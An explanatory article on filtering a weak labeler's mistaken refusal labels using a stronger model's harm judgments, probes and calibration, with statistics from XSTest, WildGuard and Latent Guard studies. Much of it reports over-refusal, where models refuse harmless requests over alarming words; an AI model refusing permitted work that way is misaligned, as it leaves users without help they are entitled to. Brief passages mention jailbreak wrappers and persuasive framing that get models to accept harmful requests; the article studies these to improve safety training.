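# Filtering or Reweighting Weak Refusal Labels with the Strong Model's Own Harm Judgments

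## Why would a strong model learn a weak model's mistaken refusals?

In safety training, an AI assistant learns to answer most requests and refuse those that would help someone do harm. Each training example needs a label, either "comply" or "refuse". Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so a developer may get them from another model, which may be smaller and more cautious than the one being trained. The smaller model then labels some harmless requests "refuse". Filtering or reweighting is a proposed fix in which the developer uses the stronger model's own estimate of how harmful each request is to discard, flip or down-weight the refusals that look mistaken. No published experiment appears to have run this whole procedure and counted both the mistaken refusals it removes and the correct ones it loses, so the evidence comes from tests of its parts.

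The less capable model is the *weak labeler*, and the more capable one is the *strong model*, or the *student* when discussing its training. A refusal label is a *false refusal* if the request is harmless and a *correct catch* if it is harmful. *Over-refusal* is a trained model's habit of refusing harmless requests, and wrong labels are only one of its possible causes.

### Training on a weaker model's labels

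The general problem got its standard form from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They worked at OpenAI and had a distant worry in mind: people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. As a stand-in, they let small models supervise large ones. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct answers and had it label fresh examples. They then fine-tuned a large model on those labels. For comparison they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers, which gave them a ceiling. The result of interest is where the student lands between its supervisor and that ceiling, and they measured it as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

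PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

A PGR of 1 means that the student trained on weak labels performs as well as one trained on correct labels. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly, including its mistakes, would score 0, as the research group EleutherAI points out in its replication. The student is trained to predict the weak labels, but to score well it has to be somewhat bad at predicting them.

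Burns and colleagues used a supervisor of roughly GPT-2's ability to train GPT-4, and typically recovered about half of the gap on standard language-classification tasks. They recovered roughly 10% on reward modelling, where a model predicts which of several chatbot replies people prefer. Deciding what to refuse is arguably closer to reward modelling than to most of the classification tasks, so the lower figure is more relevant. EleutherAI later found positive PGRs on 21 datasets with small open models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B.

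More recently, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of them spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a chat-preference dataset and reached a PGR of 0.23, while a team of AI agents searching for better methods reached 0.97. Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the agents' best method then scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. How much of a supervisor's error a student avoids copying evidently varies a lot with the task, the method and the pair of models, and none of these experiments tested refusals.

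Burns and colleagues suggest that a student can do better than its labels because a large pretrained model already has a good internal representation of many tasks, so the labels only have to indicate the right one. In EleutherAI's Bayesian version of this idea, the labels are better evidence for the supervisor's quirks than for the true task, but the student starts with a stronger prior on the true task. Whether that prior outweighs the evidence from the labels depends on what the quirks look like.

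### What a mistaken refusal looks like

Suppose a user asks, "How do I kill the lights in this room?" This is harmless, but the word "kill" appears in many harmful requests, so a weak labeler that reacts to the word will mark the request "refuse".

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for mistaken refusals with 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones in vocabulary, such as where to buy a can of coke or how to gut a fish. It also includes 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, many of which differ from a safe one by a small edit, as "kill a person" does from "kill a Python process". With its original system prompt, Llama 2, a Meta chat model from 2023, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Those scores are now out of date, but the paper's diagnosis has held up better. It blamed lexical overfitting, meaning that a model is too sensitive to particular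 words or phrases. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit of refusal behaviour, cites more recent work that likewise traces many safety failures to overgeneralisation from words or meanings.

A refusal label can enter training in two forms, and the form affects what the student learns. The label can be a single bit attached to the request, which a developer can use to train a classifier or to decide which kind of reply the student should see. It can also be a refusal written by the weak labeler, which the student learns to reproduce.

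Written refusals tend to use nearly the same text every time. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, collected replies to 1,000 harmful prompts and found that half of those from Llama-3-8B-Instruct began with "I cannot provide information". They then fine-tuned a model to answer harmful prompts with one fixed refusal and, for comparison, with one fixed, fluent, irrelevant sentence. The model learned each within about 100 training steps and repeated it on harmful prompts it had not trained on. Training on replies tailored to each prompt did not make the model's replies formulaic. At the start of training, the fixed refusal produced about as large a gradient at the model's output layer as an arbitrary fixed string did (norms of 58.56 and 54.37), while tailored replies produced a much smaller one (7.34).

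Zhang and colleagues were studying why safety training wears off, and all the refusals in these tests were warranted, but the result also bears on false refusals. A stock refusal reads the same after a question about light switches as after one about poisons, so nothing in the text ties it to a reason. The student has to infer from the requests alone when to refuse, and an alarming word is an easy cue to learn. Written refusals are also harder to correct than class labels. A developer can change a class label from "refuse" to "comply", but a written refusal has to be replaced with a new reply, which a person or model must write.

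### Scattered errors and consistent ones

Take 100 harmless requests that mention killing something: a process, the weeds, the lights. Suppose first that the weak labeler errs at random and refuses any harmless request with probability 0.15. About 15 of the 100 carry a refusal and 85 do not. A student trained with the usual loss function, cross-entropy, moves towards the share of refusals among requests that look alike to it. Here that share is 0.15, and if the student refuses only above one half, it answers all 100. The errors have made it less sure without changing its decisions. (A chat model that samples its replies would still refuse now and then.)

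Suppose instead that the weak labeler makes the same number of mistakes overall, but makes them whenever a request contains the word "kill". All 100 requests are then labeled with a refusal. The share is 1, and the student that best fits these labels refuses every request. More data of the same kind does not help, because the additional labels follow the same rule.

Burns and colleagues tested this contrast with simple classifiers on a dataset of science questions. In one condition, the weak labels came from a classifier that used a subset of the student's own features. The student could therefore reproduce its mistakes exactly, and hardly improved on it. In another, they flipped true labels at random until the labels were as accurate as the weak classifier's, and the student was much more accurate than its labels. They also flipped the labels of the longest prompts, which is about as close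 as their tests come to an error triggered by a surface feature. Students overfitted to these errors much faster than to those of a real weak model. In the most extreme version, they wrote the weak label into the prompt itself, and average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

However, Burns and colleagues also found that, with real weak supervisors, larger students copied the supervisor's errors less than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to copy them. This may reflect the particular errors that small language models make, which could be irregular and hard to imitate, and they acknowledge that their results may be too optimistic for this reason. A habit of refusing at the word "kill" would be easy to imitate. Even in their main experiments, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so the students did learn some of the errors. On reward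 modelling, with a large gap between the two models, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had finished one pass through its data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory, that too much training on weak labels leads the strong model to overfit to them.

Theory also helps to say which errors survive. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, split a supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it cannot. In their main case the student's expected squared error is

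A + ‖Pe‖²

where *e* is the supervisor's error, *P* keeps only the part that the student can represent, and *A* is the error that would remain even with true labels. Everything outside *P* drops out. They give two cases in which the weak supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, and the student's error comes to 3 in one and 6 in the other. The accuracy of a weak labeler therefore does not settle how much harm its labels do. The result holds for linear learners with squared loss, and full fine-tuning of a language model is neither. As a guide to intuition, though, it is unkind to the case at hand: a large language model can certainly represent "refuse if the request mentions killing".

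Alarming words are spuriously correlated with the right answer, meaning that they usually accompany it without being the reason for it. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied how such correlations affect a student. In their model, a student given enough weak labels always beats its teacher if minority examples, where the correlation doesn't hold, make up the same share of the teacher's training data and of the data it labels for the student. If the shares differ, the student can fail to beat its teacher even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference. Results on four image datasets broadly matched the model. When a teacher had learned the correlation, the student's advantage shrank as Liu and colleagues made the student's data more balanced.

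The experiments did not include refusals, but if this result carries over to them, adding many harmless requests with alarming words to the training set is a poor way to fix over-refusal when the weak labeler still labels those requests. The student would mostly get more wrong labels.

### The one pilot on safety

The closest direct test is small. Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024), in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, had GPT-2 small supervise GPT-2 medium in telling unsafe prompts from safe ones. Their dataset held 6,421 unsafe prompts and 5,047 safe ones. The weak model scored 0.725, the student 0.750 and the ceiling 0.863, so

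PGR = (0.750 − 0.725) / (0.863 − 0.725) = 0.181

When several weak supervisors were combined by voting, the student's score rose slightly to 0.754, but PGR fell slightly to 0.174 because the supervisors had improved as well.

A student that recovers 18% of the gap keeps most of its supervisor's shortfall. Ye and colleagues do not report the two kinds of error separately, so we can't tell how much of that shortfall comes from refusing safe prompts and how much from missing unsafe ones. If the score is plain accuracy and the test prompts had the same mix as the dataset, a score of 0.750 could come from a student that refuses 57% of safe prompts and misses no unsafe ones, or from one that misses 45% of unsafe prompts and refuses no safe ones. In the example they print, the weak model and the student both recognise a safe prompt and miss an unsafe one, which is the opposite of over-caution.

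The safe prompts are also a problem. The existing datasets had too few, so Ye and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write "safe and useful prompts". That wording doesn't specify harmless prompts that look harmful, such as questions about killing the lights, so these were probably rare. Even a score split by direction of error might therefore have revealed little about mistaken refusals of such prompts.

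### 3,000 refusals, and which to trust

In a hypothetical example, a developer has 10,000 requests, of which 2,000 are harmful. The weak labeler refuses 90% of the harmful requests and 15% of the harmless ones.

| | Label "refuse" | Label "comply" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,800 (correct catches) | 200 | 2,000 |
| Harmless | 1,200 (false refusals) | 6,800 | 8,000 |
| Total | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |

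The labels are correct for 8,600 of the 10,000 requests, but the share of refusals that are correct, *q*, is only 1,800 / 3,000 = 0.6. This is mostly because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones four to one. If the 1,200 mistaken refusals are scattered, the student may not learn many of them, but if they cluster around a few dozen alarming words, it can learn to refuse requests that contain those words.

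The developer can see only the columns of this table, not the rows. The weak labeler was meant to avoid the expense of checking 3,000 refusals by hand. But the strong model may separate the rows better than the weak labeler did. Röttger and colleagues noticed that when Llama 2 was given prompts set in a safe context, such as a video game, it mostly recognised the context but refused anyway. A model's estimate of harm can therefore differ from its decision to refuse, and the estimate may be better.

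The proposal uses the strong model's harm judgments to decide which of the 3,000 refusals to trust. The filter keeps a refusal label if the strong model judges the request harmful. Otherwise, it removes the label, changes it to "comply" or gives it less weight in training. The filter checks only refusals, so the 200 harmful requests that the weak labeler let through keep their incorrect labels. Whenever the strong model mistakes a refused harmful request for a harmless one, the filter also discards or weakens a correct refusal label. The strong model's average accuracy is a poor guide to how often this happens, because the filter uses its judgments only on requests that a weaker model has already flagged.

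## How reliable is the strong model's answer when it is asked whether a request is harmful?

Asking the strong model whether a request is harmful is simpler than reading a harm judgment from its internal activations. Researchers call this zero-shot judgment because the prompt contains no worked examples.

### Putting the question

Take "How do I kill the lights in this room?" The developer places it in a prompt that explains what counts as harmful and offers two answers, (A) harmful and (B) harmless. The model doesn't need to write a full reply. Before it produces each token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every possible token. The developer reads off the probabilities of "A" and "B" and rescales them to sum to 1:

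h = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

If P(A) is 0.06 and P(B) is 0.54, then *h* is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.54) = 0.1, ignoring the 0.4 assigned to other tokens. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) reads judgments this way and also asks for a confidence from 1 to 10, which is useful when an API hides the probabilities.

The answer may depend on the wording of the question, so a developer can ask in several ways and average the results. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, tested the effect of wording on a different question, whether a text agrees with its source. They asked each of four models four versions of the question and measured how consistent its answers were with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Kappa was 0.75 for PaLM 2, 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Llama 3 8B.

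The model can also reason in writing before it judges an item. In Hu's tests, Llama-3.1-8B answered immediately and called 85% of harmless items harmful. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of that model with further training in reasoning, reasoned first and called 17% of harmless items harmful, but it missed 21% of harmful items, compared with 8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The two models differ in training as well as in whether they reason first, so reasoning may explain only part of the difference in results.

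### Why not just see whether the model refuses?

Instead of asking the strong model whether each request is harmful, a developer could send it the request and see whether it refuses. But a model can refuse a request without judging it harmful, so a chat model that over-refuses may refuse the question about the lights and confirm the weak labeler's mistake.

Models also often fail to refuse harmful requests. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested 15 open chat models on requests rewritten with new wording, persuasive framing or jailbreak wrappers (text meant to get past a model's safety training). The models refused only 32% of the harmful ones. If a weak labeler had correctly flagged all of these harmful requests, a filter that relied on the strong model's refusals would have discarded about two thirds of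 those labels. The true refusal rate is probably somewhat higher, because Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a stock phrase, and some of the other replies hedged or declined in different words.

Asking the model directly whether a request is harmful avoids some of this problem, but a chat model's refusal training probably also shaped what it calls harmful.

### False alarms and misses

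The strong model makes a *false alarm* when it judges a harmless request harmful, and a *miss* when it judges a harmful request harmless. When its judgments are used to filter the weak refusal labels, a false alarm leaves a false refusal in the training data, and a miss removes a correct one.

On clear cases, even small chat models make few errors of either kind. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that three such models, including Llama-3.1-8B, were right on 96.5% to 100% of prompts from two sets of ordinary instructions and two sets of openly malicious requests. But few of the requests that a weak labeler flags will be ordinary instructions.

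Hu used harder material, taking about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks. Roughly half of the items were harmful. Some benchmarks consist of statements or descriptions of actions. XSTest, which includes safe and unsafe prompts that look alike, and WildGuard, which includes adversarial prompts, are closer to what a refusal filter would receive. The table gives the percentages of false alarms and misses, in that order.

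| Model | XSTest | WildGuard | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 28 / 0 | 18 / 14 | 19 / 9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 34 / 0 | 25 / 12 | 27 / 8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21 / 0 | 12 / 27 | 15 / 26 |
| Mistral-7B | 36 / 0 | 28 / 16 | 40 / 10 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9 / 16 | 6 / 31 | 10 / 54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 / 0 | 68 / 21 | 85 / 8 |

On XSTest, five of the six models missed no unsafe prompts, but they called between 21% and 97% of the safe ones harmful. A filter built on these models would keep the correct refusals there, but also many mistaken refusals of the safe requests it is meant to help. Misses were more of a problem on WildGuard, where every model missed at least 12% of the harmful prompts.

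At the rates for all seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-32B would remove 977 of the 1,200 false refusals in the earlier example and 157 of the 1,800 correct catches. OLMo-2-7B would remove more of the false refusals (1,082), but also 974 of the correct catches.

The strong model may not be the best judge available. WildGuard 7B, a classifier built for moderation, had a false alarm rate of 13% and a miss rate of 11% on six of the benchmarks. That is a better balance than most of the general models achieved, although WildGuard's training data overlap with one of those benchmarks.

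There is less evidence for newer and larger models. In Hu's tests, gpt-4.1-mini had 6% false alarms and 25% misses, and gpt-5.4-mini had 10% and 19%. To audit the benchmark labels, Hu also had gpt-5.5 and claude-opus-4-8 label 25 items from each of six benchmarks under a written policy. Both matched all 25 XSTest labels, but they may have seen XSTest in training, since it has been public since 2023. On another benchmark, Aegis, the two models agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.91) but much less with the labels (0.68 and 0.61). The labels may be wrong, or both models may make the same mistakes, and we can't tell which from their agreement alone.

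*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports that 19 frontier models detected between 49% and 96% of 49 adversarial prompts. Fifteen of them raised no false alarms on 20 benign prompts, and the other four raised one each. Twenty prompts are too few to rule out a substantial false-alarm rate, since a model with a true rate of 14% would still make no errors on them about one time in twenty. In the same tests, gpt-5.5, which had matched every XSTest label in Hu's audit, scored every input near 1.0, so a filter using those scores would keep every refusal. A model can evidently judge well under one procedure and be useless under another, so a developer would want to test the exact prompt on some requests with known answers first.

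### How far wording and confidence can be trusted

Some of the false alarms come from the form of the question. When Hu swapped the letters for the two options, Llama-3.1-8B's false-alarm rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%. Rewording the instruction instead lowered it to 49%. On WildGuard, swapping the letters cut Gemma-2-9B's false-alarm rate from 25% to 6% but raised its miss rate from 12% to 30%. Across four models and three benchmarks, the swap reversed which error was more common in 4 of 12 cases, and the rewording did so in 1.

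*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found something similar for models that judge replies instead of requests. Across 12 versions of the prompt, the share of replies that one model called harmful varied by up to 24.2 percentage points. Running the same prompt again doesn't solve the problem, since changing the random seed barely changed the error rates in Hu's tests. Averaging can cancel some of this variation only if it covers different wordings and both orders of the options.

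A filter that acts only on confident judgments, or that turns them into weights, also needs the probabilities to mean something. A model is well calibrated if, among requests that it scores at 0.9, about 90% are harmful. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE), which *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) defines by sorting *N* predictions into *M* bins according to confidence:

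ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the set of predictions in bin *m*, and the confidence of a yes-or-no judgment is the larger of *h* and 1 − *h*. In Hu's tests, the six general models had ECEs from 0.126 to 0.368, and all were overconfident.

Temperature scaling corrects much of this. It divides the log-odds, log(P(A)/P(B)), by a constant *T* and converts the result back into a probability. The best *T* for Gemma-2-9B was about 6.2, which changes a raw *h* of 0.002, near certainty that a request is harmless, to 0.27, a weak judgment that it is harmless. Scaling reduced ECE to between 0.035 and 0.118 across the six models. Hu fitted *T* on about 700 items with known labels, so a developer would also need some trusted labels.

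Temperature scaling does not make a model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It keeps every judgment on the same side of 0.5 and the requests in the same order, so a filter that cuts at 0.5 discards the same labels as before. A low ECE is also weak evidence that a model's judgments are accurate. OLMo-2-7B had nearly the lowest ECE of the six models but missed more than half of the harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B's ECE was 0.03 on harmful items but 0.73 on harmless ones, and a filter for false refusals depends on accurate judgments of harmless items.

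Ranking the judgments by confidence may be more useful, though how much it helps depends on the model. When Qwen2.5-32B answered only the half of the items it was most confident about, its error rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4%, while OLMo-2-7B's fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%.

### When a model disagrees with a label

In these tests, the benchmark supplied the correct answers. A filter uses only the weak label and the strong model's judgment, so when they conflict, there is no correct answer to show which one is wrong. Researchers have studied the same problem in ordinary datasets with human labels.

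An early approach used training loss. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, fine-tuned a language model on a dataset's labels, errors included, and ranked held-out examples by

loss = −log p(label | text)

so that the labels to which the model gave the lowest probability came first. They then flagged as many labels as the dataset had errors. In a dataset of tweets with part-of-speech labels, they replaced 5% of the labels with mistakes that human annotators had really made, and 66% of the flagged labels were wrong, about 13 times what random picking would give. In another version, the mistakes were majority verdicts of crowd workers and made up 20% of the labels. There, 48% of the flagged labels were wrong, little more than twice the chance rate.

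The likely reason is that the fine-tuned model had learned the systematic errors and so no longer gave them a low probability. The same could happen with refusals triggered by the word "kill", so it seems safer to collect the strong model's harm judgments before it trains on the weak labels.

Nahum and colleagues avoided the problem by using models that had not trained on the labels they were checking. They averaged the probabilities from four models and four prompts and compared the result with the original labels in four datasets of summaries, dialogue, fact-checking and paraphrases. In samples of 160 examples from each dataset, the models disagreed with between 17.5% and 39.4% of the labels. Two of the researchers then re-annotated the disputed examples without seeing the original label or the models' answer, and concluded that between 6% and 21% of all the labels were wrong. So the models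 were right in 28% of disputes in the worst dataset and 62% in the best, or a little under half overall. When the models were more than 95% confident, they were right in more than two thirds of disputes.

When the models disagreed with a label, the label was wrong about half the time, but confident disagreement was decent evidence of a mistake. Removing or flipping the labels that the models confidently disagreed with improved a smaller classifier by up to 4%, and flipping worked better than removing when confidence was high. Changing randomly chosen labels did not have this effect.

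I'd be careful about carrying the two-thirds figure over to refusals, though.

A summary can be checked against its source, but harmfulness depends partly on the developer's policy. Nahum and colleagues also treated every undisputed label as correct, so their method cannot find a *shared error*, where the labeler and the checking model make the same mistake. If the weak labeler refuses a harmless request because it contains the word "kill", and the strong model reacts to the word in the same way, the two will agree and the false refusal will stay in the data.

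### Getting a judgment from a base model

The strong model may be a pretrained base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained to answer questions or refuse requests. Refusal training hasn't made its judgments over-cautious, but the model is bad at answering when asked whether a request is harmful. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, gave a Llama base model a carefully tuned prompt and asked which of two replies was more helpful and harmless. It was right about 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

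Their alternative, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for a whole set of labels that makes sense to the model. It gives a labeled dataset *D* the score

U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labeled examples) − I(D)

The sum is high when the model can predict each label *yᵢ* from its input *xᵢ* and the other labeled examples, which suggests that the labels follow one concept the model already has. *I(D)* counts contradictions, such as labeling reply A better than B and also B better than A, and α balances the two terms. The search starts from about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the rest, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally keeps changes that lower it, but does so less often as the search goes on.

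Without human labels, ICM came close to training on correct labels for judging whether answers were true (90.9% against 92.0%) and whether mathematical solutions were right (77.0% against 78.1%). On the Alpaca dataset's comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, a Llama model reached 68.0% when trained on ICM's labels, 65.5% with labels from single human annotators and 65.2% with labels from GPT-4o. Wen and colleagues suggest that the human data used to train chat models may limit how well they judge helpfulness and harmlessness. That would favour asking a base model, but ICM's lead was under three points, and the task rates replies on both qualities together and doesn't separately test judgments of whether a request is harmful.

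They also used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched one trained with production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

One practical difficulty in applying ICM to refusal labels is that the search could give every request the same label. This almost always happened on Alpaca when Wen and colleagues removed the rule against contradictions, which prevents two replies from each being labeled better than the other. Refusal labels have no equally simple rule to stop the search from marking everything "comply", because two requests can both be harmless.

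ICM also finds only concepts already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with a made-up preference for poems that mention the sun, where ICM did no better than guessing. A developer's refusal policy may include similar preferences. Most models will have some idea of why instructions for making a poison are harmful, but a rule against recommending particular medicines, for example, is a company's choice. If the weak labeler correctly applies such a rule, a strong model using its own idea of harm may well count those refusals as mistakes.

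## What can internal probes reveal that the model's answers do not?

A language model represents each token of a request as a long list of numbers, called *activations* (3,584 of them in Qwen2.5-7B), which every layer updates. A probe is a simple classifier that takes these numbers as input, so a developer can use one to estimate how harmful a request is without asking the model. This could help with a base model, which answers questions badly, and with a chat model whose training has made its answers too cautious.

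### Scoring a request by its activations

A *difference-in-means* probe needs only two averages. The developer runs the model on requests known to be harmful, records the activations at one chosen token and layer, and averages them to get μ_harmful. Harmless requests give μ_harmless in the same way. A new request with activations *h* gets the score

s = cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless)

where cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. A positive score means that the request is closer to the harmful average.

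Suppose each vector has two numbers instead of 3,584. The harmful average is (1, 3), the harmless average is (3, 1), and the question about killing the lights gives (2.5, 1.5). The question's similarity is 0.76 to the harmful average and 0.98 to the harmless average, so *s* is −0.22 and the probe classifies the question as harmless.

The name comes from the vector v = μ_harmful − μ_harmless, the *harmfulness direction*. If the two averages have the same length, *s* is proportional to h·v / ‖h‖, so it measures how closely the request's activations align with *v*. Another common probe is logistic regression, which uses labeled examples to fit a weight for each number in *h* instead of taking averages.

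How well a probe works depends on which layer it reads. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tracked a similar score through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For harmful prompts, the score stayed near zero in roughly the first eight layers, rose steadily through the middle ones and ended at about 0.4 or higher. It averaged near zero throughout for benign prompts. Three other model families showed the same pattern. A probe on an early layer would therefore detect little difference between harmful and benign prompts.

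### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Chat software adds a few template tokens after the user's request to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. The activations at each token draw on all the tokens before it, so the last token of the request and the last token of the template both carry information about the whole request. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that these two positions carry different information in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2).

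Llama 3, Qwen2 and Llama 2 refused harmful requests less often when the template tokens after the request were missing. Refusal rates fell from 96% to 58.9% for Llama 3, from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2 and from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2. Part of the decision to refuse apparently forms only after the request has ended.

Zhao and colleagues then computed one average activation for harmful requests that a model had refused and another for harmless requests that it had answered. These averages can't separate harm from refusal, because the two coincide in every example. So they compared the model's mistakes with both averages. At the last token of the request, harmless requests that the model had refused were mostly closer to the harmless average, and harmful requests that it had accepted were mostly closer to the harmful one. At the last template token the pattern reversed, and requests grouped by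 whether the model had refused them. The last token of the request was the only position they tried where both kinds of mistake grouped by harm in all three models.

A chat model may therefore refuse the question about the lights even though its activations at the question mark place it among harmless requests.

### The inverted question

Grouping shows only a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the activations. They computed the harmfulness direction at the last token of the request and a *refusal direction* at the last template token. Adding either to the activations of harmless requests could make a model refuse them. In Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. This test can't distinguish a direction that represents harm from one that represents only refusal, because adding either would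 be expected to increase refusals.

After each request, they added a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request the right answer is "No", which is also how a refusal might begin. A direction that represents harm should change this answer to "Certainly", while one that represents refusal should leave it at "No".

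In Qwen2, subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful requests changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The other models and wordings gave similar results. With harmless requests, subtracting the refusal direction tended to produce "Certainly", as if it affected only the form of the reply.

The two directions were not tested in quite the same way. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but had to add the refusal direction to every token because it otherwise had little effect. They also reworded the question for some models, which sometimes ignored it and answered the original request. Even so, the two directions seem to carry different information, because they had opposite effects.

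If a chat model refuses the question about the lights, a probe built from its refusal direction will give the question a high score. A filter that uses this probe will then keep the false refusal, just as it would if it used the model's own refusals.

Such a probe is easy to build by accident. Zhao and colleagues point out that earlier studies usually took activations at the last template token and assumed that the difference between those for harmful and harmless requests represented harmfulness. If the chat model refuses every harmful example and answers every harmless one, refusal and harmfulness coincide throughout the data, so the examples can't be used to detect the error.

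The refusal signal isn't specific to safety, either. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares requests that models refuse for safety or privacy reasons with requests they decline because they can't know the answer, such as questions about fictional people. The paper matches each with a similar request that the models answer. At the end of the prompt, the two refusal directions had a cosine similarity between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. A probe trained only on the safety refusals also separated the unanswerable questions from their matches with 80% to 86% accuracy. A filter built on this signal might therefore keep a false refusal of a harmless question because the strong model doesn't know the answer.

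The choice of token may matter less in a base model, since it has had no refusal training, but Zhao and colleagues tested only chat models.

### What Latent Guard caught and missed

Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness signal into a detector, Latent Guard. It computes *s* at the last token of the request in every layer, averages the results and classifies the request as harmful if the average is positive. They computed the two reference averages from 100 requests labeled harmful and 100 labeled harmless. They compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, a Meta model trained to classify unsafe text. The table gives the percentage of requests that each detector classified correctly.

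| Chat model | Detector | Harmless requests it had refused | Harmful requests it had accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Latent Guard | 100 | 93.9 |
| Llama 2 | Llama Guard 3 | 84.4 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3 | Latent Guard | 78.5 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3 | Llama Guard 3 | 50.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2 | Latent Guard | 91.6 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2 | Llama Guard 3 | 50.0 | 59.4 |

These figures cover only selected failures, so they don't measure a detector's accuracy on ordinary requests. The refused harmless requests came from the XSTest benchmark, and the accepted harmful ones came from Sorry-Bench. Llama Guard's scores vary between rows because each chat model made different mistakes.

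The results for refused harmless requests are encouraging and compare well with those from direct questions. Latent Guard raised false alarms on 21.5% of the safe XSTest prompts that Llama 3 had refused, and these prompts should be harder to classify than average. When Hu questioned the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B directly, its false-alarm rate on XSTest's safe prompts was at least 33% under every wording of the question.

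But the pool of harmless reference examples included other XSTest prompts, which may have raised these figures. The groups may also have been tiny, since 11 correct out of 12 would give Qwen2's figure and 11 out of 14 would give Llama 3's. If Qwen2's group had only 12 prompts, the true rate could be as low as about 60%.

The results for accepted harmful requests are much worse in the two newer models. Qwen2's probe classified 45.4% of them as harmless, and Llama 3's classified 40.7%. So a probe can recognise most false refusals and still miss many harmful requests. These misses matter for a filter because the strong model has the most to learn from the weak labeler's refusals on harmful requests that it would accept.

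Suppose that 300 of the 1,800 correct catches in the running example are requests of this kind. A filter that relied on the strong model's refusals would discard all 300 labels. At the rates in the table, a filter using Llama 2's probe would discard only about 18, but one using Qwen2's would still discard about 136, nearly half.

Latent Guard detected some kinds of disguised harmful requests better than Llama Guard and others worse. When Zhao and colleagues used persuasive framing to get harmful requests accepted, Latent Guard detected between 41.6% and 75% of them, and Llama Guard at most 17.8%. Persuasion sometimes moved the activations to the harmless side, so the model's internal judgment had changed too. When they put requests to Qwen2 inside jailbreak templates, Latent Guard detected 53.5% and Llama Guard 91.4%.

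Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores of those requests hardly changed. Training on false refusals pushes models toward refusing instead, so its effect on the harmfulness scores would need a separate test.

### How many labels a probe needs

Latent Guard's 200 labels are few enough to write by hand. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, give a better idea of how well a probe can work with that many labels. They trained probes on 20 base models, using between 32 and a million labels. They measured error as 1 − AUROC, where AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives an error of 0.5.

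Their general-harm dataset consists of *minimal pairs*, requests that share most of their words but differ in harm. For example, one request asks which home printer makes passable "twenty pound notes", and the harmless version asks about "stage money notes". The table shows how many labels a probe needed to reach a given error on such pairs, for three sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Target error | 0.5B | 7B | 72B |
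|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 600 | 96 | 32 or fewer |
| 0.15 | 3,200 | 330 | 36 |
| 0.10 | 560,000 | 920 | 120 |
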